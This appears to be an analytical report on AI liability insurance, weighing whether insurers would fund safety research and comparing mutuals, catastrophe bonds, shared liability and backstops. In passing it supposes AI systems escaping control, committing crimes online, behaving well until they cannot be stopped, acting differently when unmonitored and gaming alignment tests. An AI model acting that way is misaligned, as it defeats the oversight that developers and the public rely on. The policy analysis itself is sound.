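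High policy limits clearly explain insurers' safety work only in nuclear power. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Studies of pollution insurance that he reviews also suggest that high limits matter. Cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce accidents, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes increases them. But car insurers funded crash tests even though most drivers have low limits, because they were paying for so many crashes. Large total claims can apparently lead insurers to invest in safety even when each policy has a low limit, provided that insurers share the cost of reducing those claims.

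Earlier technologies changed slowly, which gave insurers time to learn. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing a product, putting it into use and learning from the results takes about 50 years for nuclear plants, 10 for cars and eight months for AI agents. They hope the shorter cycle will let AI insurers improve safety faster, but it could also make the insurers' evidence obsolete sooner. The Closed Claims Project took four years to publish its 1989 study, and AI agents would go through six eight-month cycles in that time. Direct tests, like those at UL and IIHS, avoid that delay.

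In the four successes, insurers also had help from organizations with their own authority. Governments enforced electrical codes and vehicle standards, the anesthesiologists' society set rules for its own profession, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. Without that help, an insurer that demands an expensive precaution can lose the customer to a less demanding rival.

Five cases cannot show which of these conditions is essential, especially since Trout and colleagues chose the successes to illustrate what insurers can achieve. Asbestos shows that a slow-changing technology and very large losses are not enough for insurers to improve safety. Workers inhaled the fibres in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, when higher premiums could no longer protect those workers.

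## Economic arguments on whether insurance steers research

Property insurers paid for electrical testing, and car insurers for crash tests, because they were already paying for the fires and the crashes. The AI losses that insurers now choose to cover are mostly small and frequent. If insurers support AI research for the same reason, they will favour work on error rates over work on rare disasters. The effect on the field depends on what an insurer gains from research and what the researchers would have done without that support.

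### When insurance can reduce harm

Trout's article on frontier developers contains a simple model of how insurance changes the care a company takes, meaning the money and effort it puts into avoiding accidents. He starts with an ideal company that has full information and pays for all the harm it causes. It would add precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented, so insurance couldn't improve its level of care.

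Real companies are less careful because they may have too little money to pay for the harm, may expect the government to rescue them, or may be too optimistic about their own chances. Trout calls these distortions. Insurance then adds moral hazard, which grows with the policy limit. The insurer can counter it by charging careless customers more, inspecting their work or paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, which is possible only if a distortion had already made the company too careless.

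Trout concludes that insurance could do the most good for large accidents that harm people other than the product's buyers, but those are the accidents that insurers are least willing to cover. When a product harms its own buyers, the seller already has a reason to fix it, because buyers will go elsewhere. A developer that solved hallucination would take business from its rivals, so developers work on the problem with or without insurance. Developers face much less market pressure when the victims aren't customers, as would be the case if a model escaped during testing and committed crimes online.

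### A firm that cannot pay for its disaster

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion and could cause a $100 billion disaster. It would go bankrupt after paying a fifth of the loss, and the victims or taxpayers would bear the other $80 billion.

Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average, it would save society 0.1% × $100 billion, or $100 million a year, but it would save the developer only 0.1% × $20 billion, or $20 million. If the precaution costs $50 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to take it, even though it would save society twice that amount.

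Insurance can narrow this gap. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers. The table shows what the precaution would save the developer each year with and without that much cover. It also shows the savings for a smaller disaster that the developer could just afford.

| | $20 billion disaster | $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to society | $20 million | $100 million |
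| Saving to an uninsured developer | $20 million | $20 million |
| Saving if insured, at a premium that ignores the precaution | $0 | $20 million |
| Saving if insured, at a premium that reflects the precaution | $20 million | $40 million |

For the smaller disaster, insurance at a fixed premium removes the developer's reason to take the precaution, and an accurate premium only restores it. For the larger disaster, an accurate premium doubles what the developer saves by taking the precaution, because the developer now pays in advance for some of the harm it would have left to others. But the doubled saving, $40 million, is still less than the precaution costs. The developer also has little reason to buy cover for the larger disaster, since it would go bankrupt with or without it. Trout therefore thinks that a law would have to require the cover.

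Once the harm exceeds an AI developer's assets and insurance, the developer loses nothing more if the harm gets worse. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible policy. Research that showed how to reduce a $1 trillion disaster to a $100 billion one would therefore save neither the developer nor its insurer any money.

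These figures leave out some reasons for taking care. The owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits, which may be worth more than its current assets. Trout discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which this loss can make a company more careful than society needs it to be if an accident is the main threat to its survival. If the main threat is running out of money, the company takes even less care. Trout thinks AI start-ups spending their cash quickly to keep up with rivals are closer to the second case.

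Precautions cost a company that might go bankrupt slightly less than they appear to, because after a disaster the money spent on them would have gone to the victims anyway. If the chance of disaster is 0.2%, this lowers the effective cost by only a fifth of a cent per dollar.

Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay in full for harm one causes, is not the main distortion among AI developers. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion liability would not have bankrupted them, though it might have bankrupted several start-ups. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to competitors benefiting from safety research they did not pay for.

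### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), argued that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they reasoned that once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing losses. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it and attract customers with a lower price. If the insurer offers a discount instead, each customer can decide whether the precaution is worth the cost, much as a factory that pays a pollution tax decides whether to pollute less.

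One of their examples is Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car. It also deters thieves from stealing other cars, but the owner who buys it gains nothing from that. An insurer that covers many cars does gain, and Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often offer 20% discounts to owners who install one.

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), whose criticisms Trout reviews, are much more doubtful. They argue that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates, as in the table's $20 billion column, where even an accurate premium leaves the developer no more careful than it was without insurance. They also point out that an insurer can lose the benefit of making its customers safer, because a competitor that spent nothing on prevention can offer those customers a lower price, or the customers may decide they no longer need the cover.

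This objection is stronger for research than for known precautions, because any insurer can use a published study, while an insurer can limit a Lojack discount to its own customers. Ben-Shahar and Logue's main examples of research, crash tests and fire codes, came from organisations that many insurers jointly supported, as one would expect if Abraham and Schwarcz are right about competition. Trout also cites a study of Swiss housing insurance in which insurers with a monopoly, who had no competitors to take the benefit, invested more in preventing losses.

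### What research is worth to an insurer

This calculation uses invented figures to compare an insurer's return on two research projects. The first reduces routine AI errors, which cost insurers a total of $200 million a year in claims. If it cuts those claims by 10%, or $20 million, an insurer with 15% of the market saves $3 million a year.

The second project halves the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 0.1% to 0.05%. This saves society an average of $50 million a year (0.05% × $100 billion). If the insurer's only exposure is one policy with a $50 million limit, it saves an average of $25,000 a year (0.05% × $50 million).

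| | Fewer routine errors | Lower chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving to society | At least $20 million | $50 million |
| Yearly saving to the insurer | $3 million | $25,000 |
| Yearly saving to the insurer if it excludes the loss | $0 | $0 |

If each project cost $1 million a year, the insurer would pay only for the work on routine errors, although society would gain more from the work on the disaster. The insurer's choice depends on how much of each loss it covers. If insurers together covered $20 billion of the disaster, halving its chance would save them $10 million a year. An insurer with a 15% share would save $1.5 million and so would have a reason to fund both projects.

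Even the $3 million saving may not last. Competitors can use the same research to cut their prices. If they do, the insurer will have to match them when its policies come up for renewal, and it will save about $3 million once instead of every year.

An insurer could earn less in the long run if its claims fall. If premiums are one and a half times claims and a tenth of premiums is profit, a fall in claims from $30 million to $27 million would cut premiums from $45 million to $40.5 million and profit from $4.5 million to $4.05 million. The insurer would need about 11% more customers to make up the difference, and lower prices might attract them. Trout notes that scholars disagree about whether insurers ever keep risks high on purpose to protect demand for insurance.

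### The steering argument

These incentives suggest an argument that insurance will steer AI research away from the most serious dangers. It has four premises:

1. Insurers pay for research that lowers the losses they cover.
2. They cover mainly losses that they can measure.
3. Their influence is large enough to change what researchers study.
4. The work they favour displaces work on catastrophic and alignment risk.

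The argument that insurance steers research holds only if all of its premises are true. For example, if insurers prefer research on measurable failures but have little influence, their preference hardly matters to anyone else.

### Lower claims and less harm

Insurers sometimes pay for research that lowers covered losses. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, include research and education among seven ways liability insurers regulate their customers. Auto insurers, for example, have funded crash tests.

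An insurer can lower its claims without reducing harm. Trout cites a study that found employment insurers concentrated on teaching employers how to avoid lawsuits and did much less to improve the workplace. An AI insurer could similarly pay for research on the wording of a chatbot's disclaimers instead of the accuracy of its answers.

Negligence law can give an insurer a reason to avoid safety research. Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than it should have, and courts judge this largely by what others in the industry do. Suppose a study finds a safeguard that prevents half of all unauthorised payments by AI agents. Once most companies use it, those that don't will look negligent, and an insurer that covers the whole industry may have to pay more claims against them. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes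 however careful it was, so its insurer saves money whenever research prevents an accident.

A liability insurer has no losses to prevent unless its customers can be held liable. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable for it. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that S.B. 53, California's main law on frontier AI, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards but limits financial penalties to $1 million. Insurers may learn something from the reports, but the law creates few new losses for them to prevent.

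### Which comes first, cover or measurement

Insurers that name AI losses in a policy mostly choose ones they can measure, such as those tied to a fraud model's error rate. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which rules out many of the catastrophes that AI researchers worry about.

Insurers often cover a risk before they can measure it. When a new risk is modest, they usually sell small policies and learn from the claims how often losses happen. They may set prices too low at first to collect data faster than their competitors.

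Waiting for claims is too dangerous when one claim could ruin an insurer, so insurers tend to leave the market. If they have to cover such a risk, as with nuclear power, they study how a loss could happen instead of relying on past claims. Trout's examples are physics-based models of hurricanes, network models of cyberattacks and epidemiological models of disease, none of which requires a long record of identical disasters. The premise about measurement therefore describes what insurers do when they can choose what to cover, and changing what they have to cover could change what they try to measure.

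### How far insurers' influence reaches

CSIS calls insurance "the most important de facto regulator of U.S. AI deployment" and says insurers are acting mainly through exclusions. An exclusion may stop a business from using an AI system, but it does not directly change what researchers study.

Insurers are a very small source of research money. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024. The entire £2 million budget of AI2, the partnership between AXA and three British universities, is less than 0.1% of that. It could still matter in a small academic field, where funding a few salaries can determine which questions get attention.

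Premiums could influence research much more than grants do. Suppose 10,000 companies each paid $37,500 a year to insure an agent like the bank's refund agent, and insurers gave a 25% discount to those whose agents passed certain tests. The discounts would be worth up to about $94 million a year, and vendors would have good reason to support research that helped their agents pass. The market is still far from that size.

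If insurers rewarded developers for reliability, they would be adding to an incentive that customers already provide. An airline, for example, wants a chatbot that gives correct answers whether or not this lowers its insurance premium. Insurers would make more difference to research on harm to third parties, which customers put less pressure on developers to prevent, but insurers currently offer the least cover for that kind of harm.

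### A smaller share or less work

Insurers' money could reduce the share of research funding that goes to catastrophic and alignment risk without reducing the amount. Suppose other funders spend $100 million a year on those risks and $100 million on reliability. If insurers add $50 million for reliability, the share for catastrophic and alignment risk falls from 50% to 40%, but the amount stays at $100 million.

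The amount of work could fall even if the budget doesn't. Both fields hire people with similar skills, so the new money may raise their pay. If pay rises by 10%, $100 million buys about 9% less work. The drop should shrink as better pay attracts more people to the field.

Individual careers show how hard it can be to identify displacement. Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, before he co-founded AIUC. According to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, he remains on METR's board, and Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, is on the board of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk. Dattani's move looks like a shift from frontier risks to ordinary ones, but he and Kvist may have brought some concern about catastrophic risk into insurance.

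Displacement could also happen within one team. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker who divides time between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In a simple version of their model, the worker will put in, say, 40 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how they are split between the tasks. The employer can ask for 20 hours on each task and get them. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, the worker spends all 40 hours on it, and perhaps a few more. The employer may therefore be better off paying no bonus. A common example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who stops teaching anything that isn't on the test.

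If insurers offered discounts for low error rates and nothing for alignment research, a developer's safety team might shift its effort from alignment to reducing errors. Researchers care what they work on, so a small discount would probably move only some of them. Many buyers of AI insurance, such as a firm that sells an AI agent for handling refunds, have no alignment research to cut. The risk is greatest at frontier developers and specialist testing firms, where the same people can do both kinds of work.

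The neglect of catastrophic risk also has causes unrelated to insurance. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. In another version of the question, which listed biased decisions as an example of safety research, about as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, although a change in wording is indirect evidence. He also notes that OpenAI disbanded its only team dedicated to the safety and control of future superhuman systems.

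His explanation is that developers are racing for market share and that much safety research benefits everyone, including competitors. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI also describes alignment research as a public good, and argues that liability alone will not produce enough of it. Insurers that decline to pay for this research leave an existing shortfall in place, but they worsen it only if they also draw away people or money that would have gone to the research.

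### Research that serves both aims

Some research that insurers want would also help with catastrophic and alignment risk. In the example with higher pay, other funders get about $9.1 million less work on those risks, while insurers' $50 million buys about $45.5 million worth of work, both measured at the old rates of pay. If a fifth of the insurers' work also helps with those risks, it makes up for the loss, and a larger share increases the total. Nobody has measured either the effect on pay or the overlap, so the calculation shows only that a fairly modest overlap could turn the loss into a gain.

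Logging and monitoring could plausibly help both insurers and alignment researchers. An insurer can use a record of an agent's actions to check whether a claim is valid, and an alignment researcher can use the same record to look for actions that the agent left out of its own account. Red teaming can also help both, since an attack that makes an agent send money to a fraudster may work against more dangerous systems too.

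Insurers' interests overlap only partly with the aims of AI reliability research. A red team working for an insurer has little reason to continue once it has found the attacks most likely to cause claims, so it may never check whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest it isn't being monitored.

Trout expects that a specialised insurer that had to cover catastrophes would support research on controlling untrustworthy agents, on tests for dangerous abilities, and possibly on interpretability. He is not describing the present market. He thinks even such a specialised insurer would not fund new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its policyholders' existing products. Some researchers believe that safe advanced AI will require such new approaches, for example systems with mathematically proven guarantees.

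### Why reinsurers might study large failures

Reinsurers have a stronger reason than most insurers to study failures that affect many companies at once, because they take on risks from many insurers. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies, holding enough capital to cover failures with a shared cause cost $7.92 million a year. If research made the failures independent, that cost would fall to $72,000. The saving of about $7.8 million is more than twice what the insurer gained from the work on routine errors, even though the expected loss is unchanged.

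This incentive weakens for rarer events, because European capital rules can leave out a loss expected less than once in 200 years. Trout mentions another common benchmark, once in 250 years, which is only slightly stricter. The $100 billion disaster had a yearly chance of 0.1%, or once in 1,000 years, so halving that chance would free no capital under either test. Reinsurers therefore have a good reason to study a faulty model update that might hit thousands of customers once in a century, but a much weaker reason to study the disasters that most worry alignment researchers.

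Trout and colleagues urge insurers and reinsurers to support a research body on systemic AI risk, modelled on IIHS. They also want reinsurers to develop or commission catastrophe scenarios. But they advise insurers to exclude risks that are currently uninsurable, such as losses from a failure at a model provider. Insurers that follow both recommendations would pay to study losses they do not cover. They could still profit if the research eventually allowed them to sell that cover. For example, $100 million in new annual premiums at a 10% profit margin would earn them $10 million a year, enough to justify a substantial research budget if they shared the cost.

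## Cover for catastrophic harm from frontier AI

Frontier developers have very little insurance against a disaster caused by their own models. Several proposals would increase their cover, and each would give a different group a reason to fund safety research.

### What developers have now

*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon, according to people familiar with the policy. Another person said the figure was much lower. All agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar legal claims OpenAI could face. Even if the policy covered a $100 billion disaster, $300 million would pay for only 0.3% of it.

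American companies file a document called an S-1 before they first sell shares to the public. In its S-1, Anthropic warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a further warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every plausible danger in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warnings are poor evidence of how likely a disaster is. The remark about insurers is more informative because it matches what insurers have told researchers.

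A developer can also self-insure, which means paying for losses itself. Large companies often do this through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects the largest AI companies to use captives to meet any legal insurance requirement that allows them.

Anthropic could afford to self-insure against a fairly large disaster. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that its share sale in November raised more than $81 billion and valued it at $1.5 trillion. But Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, by Mowshowitz's count, so much of the cash could be gone before a court ordered it to pay damages.

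A developer that self-insures still has a reason to prevent any loss it can afford, but nobody outside the company checks whether it has underestimated the risk. Trout thinks captive insurers would do little about overconfident founders, the race for market share or the shortage of shared safety research.

### The $50 billion boundary

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. Their example of a loss below $50 billion is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Their examples of larger losses are the attacks of September 2001, at about $150 billion in today's money, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at about $20 trillion.

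The boundary is rough. Trout and colleagues say elsewhere that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would already strain private insurers. The boundary also refers to the total cost of a disaster, of which insurers may pay very little. Trout puts insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $400 million to $1.5 billion. If the outage cost $20 billion, insurers paid for 2% to 7.5% of it. So a disaster can fall well below the boundary and still leave most of its victims without compensation.

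Insurers would also need the same capital to cover other dangers. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe would cost insurers $30 billion in the United States alone.

### Putting a price on misalignment

Insurers hesitate to cover large AI losses because they lack reliable data and fear very high costs, according to EconoFact. Even with more data on ordinary failures, they would not know the chance that an advanced model will turn against its developer. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

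An underwriter would have to work with ratings like those in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Its headings call severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice "very unlikely", and describe catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The August report also raises Anthropic's overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but an underwriter can't work out from these words how much to raise the premium.

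METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

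An insurer should be wary of basing a low price on the current model's limited abilities, because the developer may release a stronger model before the policy ends. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even over months, and most insurance policies last a year.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the section on AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. An insurer that tied its cover to such a threshold could end up in court over whether the developer had crossed it.

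Personal estimates don't help much either. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one from the same company whose *Risk Report* called severe hidden misalignment very unlikely. The two statements may be compatible, since the *Risk Report* covers particular models up to July 2026 and the researcher seems to have meant AI in general. But neither is an estimate of the chance of a claim in the next 12 months.

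Suppose two underwriters are pricing a $300 million policy. One takes "very unlikely" to mean 2% and the other takes it to mean 0.1%. Both think a misaligned model would have a one in ten chance of causing a disaster that year that used up the whole limit. Their expected losses are:

2% × 10% × $300 million = $600,000

0.1% × 10% × $300 million = $30,000

The first figure is 20 times the second, but the difference might hardly affect the price. Insurers told Trout that they would charge about 6–10% of the limit for catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, or $18–30 million on this policy. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05–0.5% of its limit. The premium would also cover other dangers, such as misuse, but much of it would reflect how little the insurer knew. A developer whose research cut the risk from 2% to 0.1% would deserve a discount of $570,000, only 2–3% of the premium.

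The developer would gain more if its research also reduced the insurer's uncertainty. Tests that convincingly distinguished a safe model from a misaligned one could save the developer millions of dollars a year in premiums, even if they didn't make any model safer.

Insurers can act on a risk without pricing it accurately. Before 2000, they feared that old computer systems would misread the new date. Trout notes that they excluded the resulting losses from cover and pressed customers to repair the systems. That repair was well understood, though, and developers don't yet have an equivalent for misalignment.

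### Who pays under each proposal

Each proposal makes a different group pay for a disaster, which gives that group a reason to fund a particular kind of research.

| Proposal | Who pays in advance | Who bears the loss | What research it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover through a mutual | Frontier developers | All the developers in the mutual | Safety work that helps every member |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Developers, through premiums | The developer responsible, or its insurer | Finding the causes of near misses |
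| Catastrophe bonds | A developer or its insurer | Investors | Models of how a disaster could happen |
| Shared liability | Nobody | Rival developers, after the responsible one goes bankrupt | Safeguards that rivals can share and check |
| Government backstop | Developers, if the government charges them | Taxpayers, above the private layers | Tests of the most dangerous abilities |

### A narrow mandate and a mutual

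Trout proposes a law that would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would have to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes. The policy could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from weapons of mass destruction, or widespread failures among AI agents. The law would also bar developers from using captives and require an insurer with a high financial-strength rating.

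He compares this with a broad law that would require many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover each. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their captives, so little would change for the risks that most need attention.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide much more than $500 million of this cover. He therefore wants the government to give developers the option of forming a mutual, an insurer they own together, like NEIL in the nuclear industry. If they failed to agree, regulators would make insurance companies set up a joint underwriting association, which pools a risk that none of them would take alone. The mutual should be cheaper because it returns any surplus to its members.

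Frontier developers could afford the premiums. At 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at about $16.3 billion. If revenue continued at that pace, the premium would be roughly 0.6% of annual revenue.

A mutual could fund research that no single developer would. Suppose five developers each have a 0.5% chance per year of a $2 billion claim, for an expected loss of $10 million each, and a research programme costing $15 million a year would halve that chance for all of them. Each developer would save an expected $5 million a year, so none would pay for the programme alone. A mutual insuring all five would save an expected $25 million a year and could cover the programme's cost by charging each member $3 million.

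The members would also have a reason to watch one another. If they shared claims equally, a developer that caused a $2 billion loss would pay only $400 million of it, and its four rivals would pay the rest. Sharing losses this way weakens each developer's own incentive to prevent them, so the mutual would need the power to inspect its members and to charge careless ones more or expel them.

A mutual of five companies would have few members to share the cost of a catastrophe. If each paid $10 million a year, the mutual would need 40 years to collect enough for one claim, so members would have to put in capital at the start or promise to pay after a disaster.

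Industry capture is a more serious problem. The developers would own the body meant to restrain them, and all of them would want low premiums and early releases. Trout thinks a strict rating requirement would help the mutual resist pressure for low prices. He also addresses the related worry that insurers would lobby against stricter liability, citing a study of American legal reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. That study is weak reassurance about a mutual whose owners would include some of the richest companies in the world.

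Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one. Trout accepts that prices might depend mainly on simple facts such as the scale of a developer's operations. He argues that even a crude price would discourage developers from deploying models too quickly, and that the insurer could refuse cover to those without certain safeguards. But if a developer's premium depends only on its size, better alignment won't lower it. The incentive to fund research would then have to come from the insurer's conditions or from the members' shared losses.

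The mutual could also weaken public regulation if the government relied on the mutual's expertise instead of building its own. Trout replies that private and public regulators can help each other, and that the threat of government action often keeps private rules strict. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, although the mutual he prefers would be a separate company.

### Punitive damages for near misses

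Courts normally make a company pay for the harm it caused. Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who led the Oxford report on AI liability, proposes adding punitive damages when an accident could easily have become a catastrophe, so that developers also pay for the risk of larger accidents. He would require developers to carry insurance so that there is money to pay the damages.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage before engineers stop it. If there was a one in 1,000 chance that the same failure would have caused a $100 billion disaster, the extra damages would be:

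0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million

The developer would pay $110 million in total. It would therefore have a reason to study failures that cost little but could have cost much more. An insurer that looked only at past claims would ignore these failures. The approach also lets a court charge for the risk of a disaster so large that nobody would be left to sue.

The court would need a probability that experts cannot agree on. If the chance was one in 10,000, the extra damages would be only $10 million. In a claim over the German website that OpenAI's agents took over, the court would have to estimate how likely the same behaviour was to cause a disaster elsewhere. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, and Trout and colleagues already doubt that developers will report these voluntarily.

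Insurance might not cover punitive damages. Some American states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay them for a policyholder's own misconduct. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, but that scholars disagree about whether this would benefit society.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond moves a risk from an insurer to investors. In a simple version, investors put $500 million into a safe account for three years. The insurer pays them 8% a year, or $40 million, on top of the interest the account earns. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer takes the $500 million to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get their money back.

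Investors in a catastrophe bond put the whole sum in an account at the start, so policyholders needn't worry that they will fail to pay. Setting aside the full sum also makes the cover expensive. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, according to Trout and colleagues. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, has used them to cover earthquakes.

Some researchers hope the price of such bonds would show how large investors think AI risk is. If investors accept 8% a year, they presumably believe the annual chance of losing their money is below 8%, since they also want a profit. The price could change as new evidence about a developer's models came out.

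Trout and colleagues point out that investors know far less about a developer's AI models than the developer does. Someone would still have to pay for a costly assessment before the bond could be sold, which gives the seller a reason to fund catastrophe models. But investors who can't check the results may charge careful and reckless developers the same rate.

The price would also leave out the risk of human extinction, because investors have no reason to demand a higher rate for a disaster that would leave them dead and unable to use the money.

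### Shared liability

Benjamin Gil Friedman, whose work Trout cites, has proposed that frontier developers share the liability that remains after one of them goes bankrupt. If a company with $20 billion caused a $100 billion disaster, four surviving rivals might have to pay $20 billion each. Victims would receive far more than the bankrupt company could pay alone, and the rivals would have a strong reason to prevent such disasters.

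The company that caused the catastrophe would still lose only its own $20 billion, so its direct incentive to prevent one would be no stronger than before. The proposal depends on rivals being able to influence that company. They might share safeguards, pay for joint research or demand inspections, much as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. Trout and colleagues think AI developers already depend on each other's safety in this way, because a serious accident at one would damage the reputation of all.

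Under shared liability, a rival could ruin a careful developer that had no power to stop it. Established companies might also use the danger as an excuse to keep newcomers out. Shared liability would therefore work better alongside a mutual insurer that could inspect its members.

The law can also make liability exclusive, so that victims can sue only one designated company. Without such a rule, the developer, the cloud provider and the business that deployed the model might each buy cover for the same disaster, taking up three times as much of insurers' limited capacity. Trout thinks exclusive liability could lower premiums for this reason, as in the nuclear industry.

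### A government backstop

The Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into three layers. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government takes on the rest. Under the same limits, a $100 billion AI disaster would cost insurers $500 million, developers $13 billion and taxpayers $86.5 billion.

Trout and colleagues see the collapse of terrorism insurance after September 2001 as a reason to arrange cover for catastrophic AI harm before a disaster. Destroyed property and lost lives accounted for about $56 billion of the attacks' $150 billion cost. They attribute most of the remainder to fear, but the loss of insurance made the economic damage worse. Airlines could not fly and builders could not start major projects because their loans required cover they could no longer buy. The government had to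 step in, and later created a federal backstop that drew insurers back.

The backstop's main weakness is that it can make developers careless. Once losses from a disaster pass $13.5 billion, developers and their insurers pay nothing more. If research halved a 0.1% yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster, developers together would save an average of $6.5 million a year, and the government would save about $43 million. The government would therefore have most of the financial incentive to fund the research.

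Trout and colleagues reply that the government already bears this risk, because it can't credibly promise to refuse help to victims or a vital industry. If it commits to help in advance, it can ask for premiums, security measures or disclosure in return. It could also give insurers scores that no private tester could produce, summarizing classified tests of whether models help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

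Much depends on how the government charges for its promise. The Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest surplus, partly because no American accident has reached the top layer. Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism backstop, by contrast, as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. A flat fee could be almost as bad. Trout's example is the American oil spill fund, which charges a fixed tax on every barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. To reward safer developers, the government would have to price their risk with as little evidence as a private insurer has.

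### Human extinction

No insurance can pay out after human extinction. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that covering smaller, related disasters could help control the larger danger.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance per year of a $5 billion accident in which its agents escape control, and a much smaller chance that such an escape ends in extinction. Better monitoring would halve both chances. If the policy has a $2 billion limit, the insurer would save an average of $10 million a year (0.5% × $2 billion), so it might pay up to that much each year for monitoring. The lower chance of extinction would require no extra spending.

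This works only if the two disasters have the same causes. A badly misaligned model might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, leaving insurers no smaller accidents to learn from. Research aimed solely at that kind of model would save the insurer nothing. The insurer would also pay the same $10 million for monitoring that prevented only the smaller accident.

### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

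In July 2026, Trout and colleagues presented mutuals, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and backstops as ideas worth exploring, and left the detailed design to a future paper. Existing law gives developers little reason to buy cover for catastrophic harm. California's S.B. 53, for example, does not require insurance.

Disaster scenarios would be a cheaper first step. A regulator describes an event, such as a faulty update to a widely used model, and each insurer calculates what it would have to pay. The results show how much of the market depends on the same few companies, which no insurer can see from its own policies. Trout and colleagues asked the Council of Lloyd's, the US Federal Insurance Office and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, to commission or prompt such scenarios for AI.

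Lloyd's has already used hypothetical scenarios to estimate the cost of cyberattacks. In its 2015 scenario, an attack on the American power grid cost the economy about $1 trillion over five years. Its 2023 scenario put the global cost of a major cyberattack at $3.5 trillion. A similar exercise for AI could estimate the cost of a disaster, but not its likelihood.

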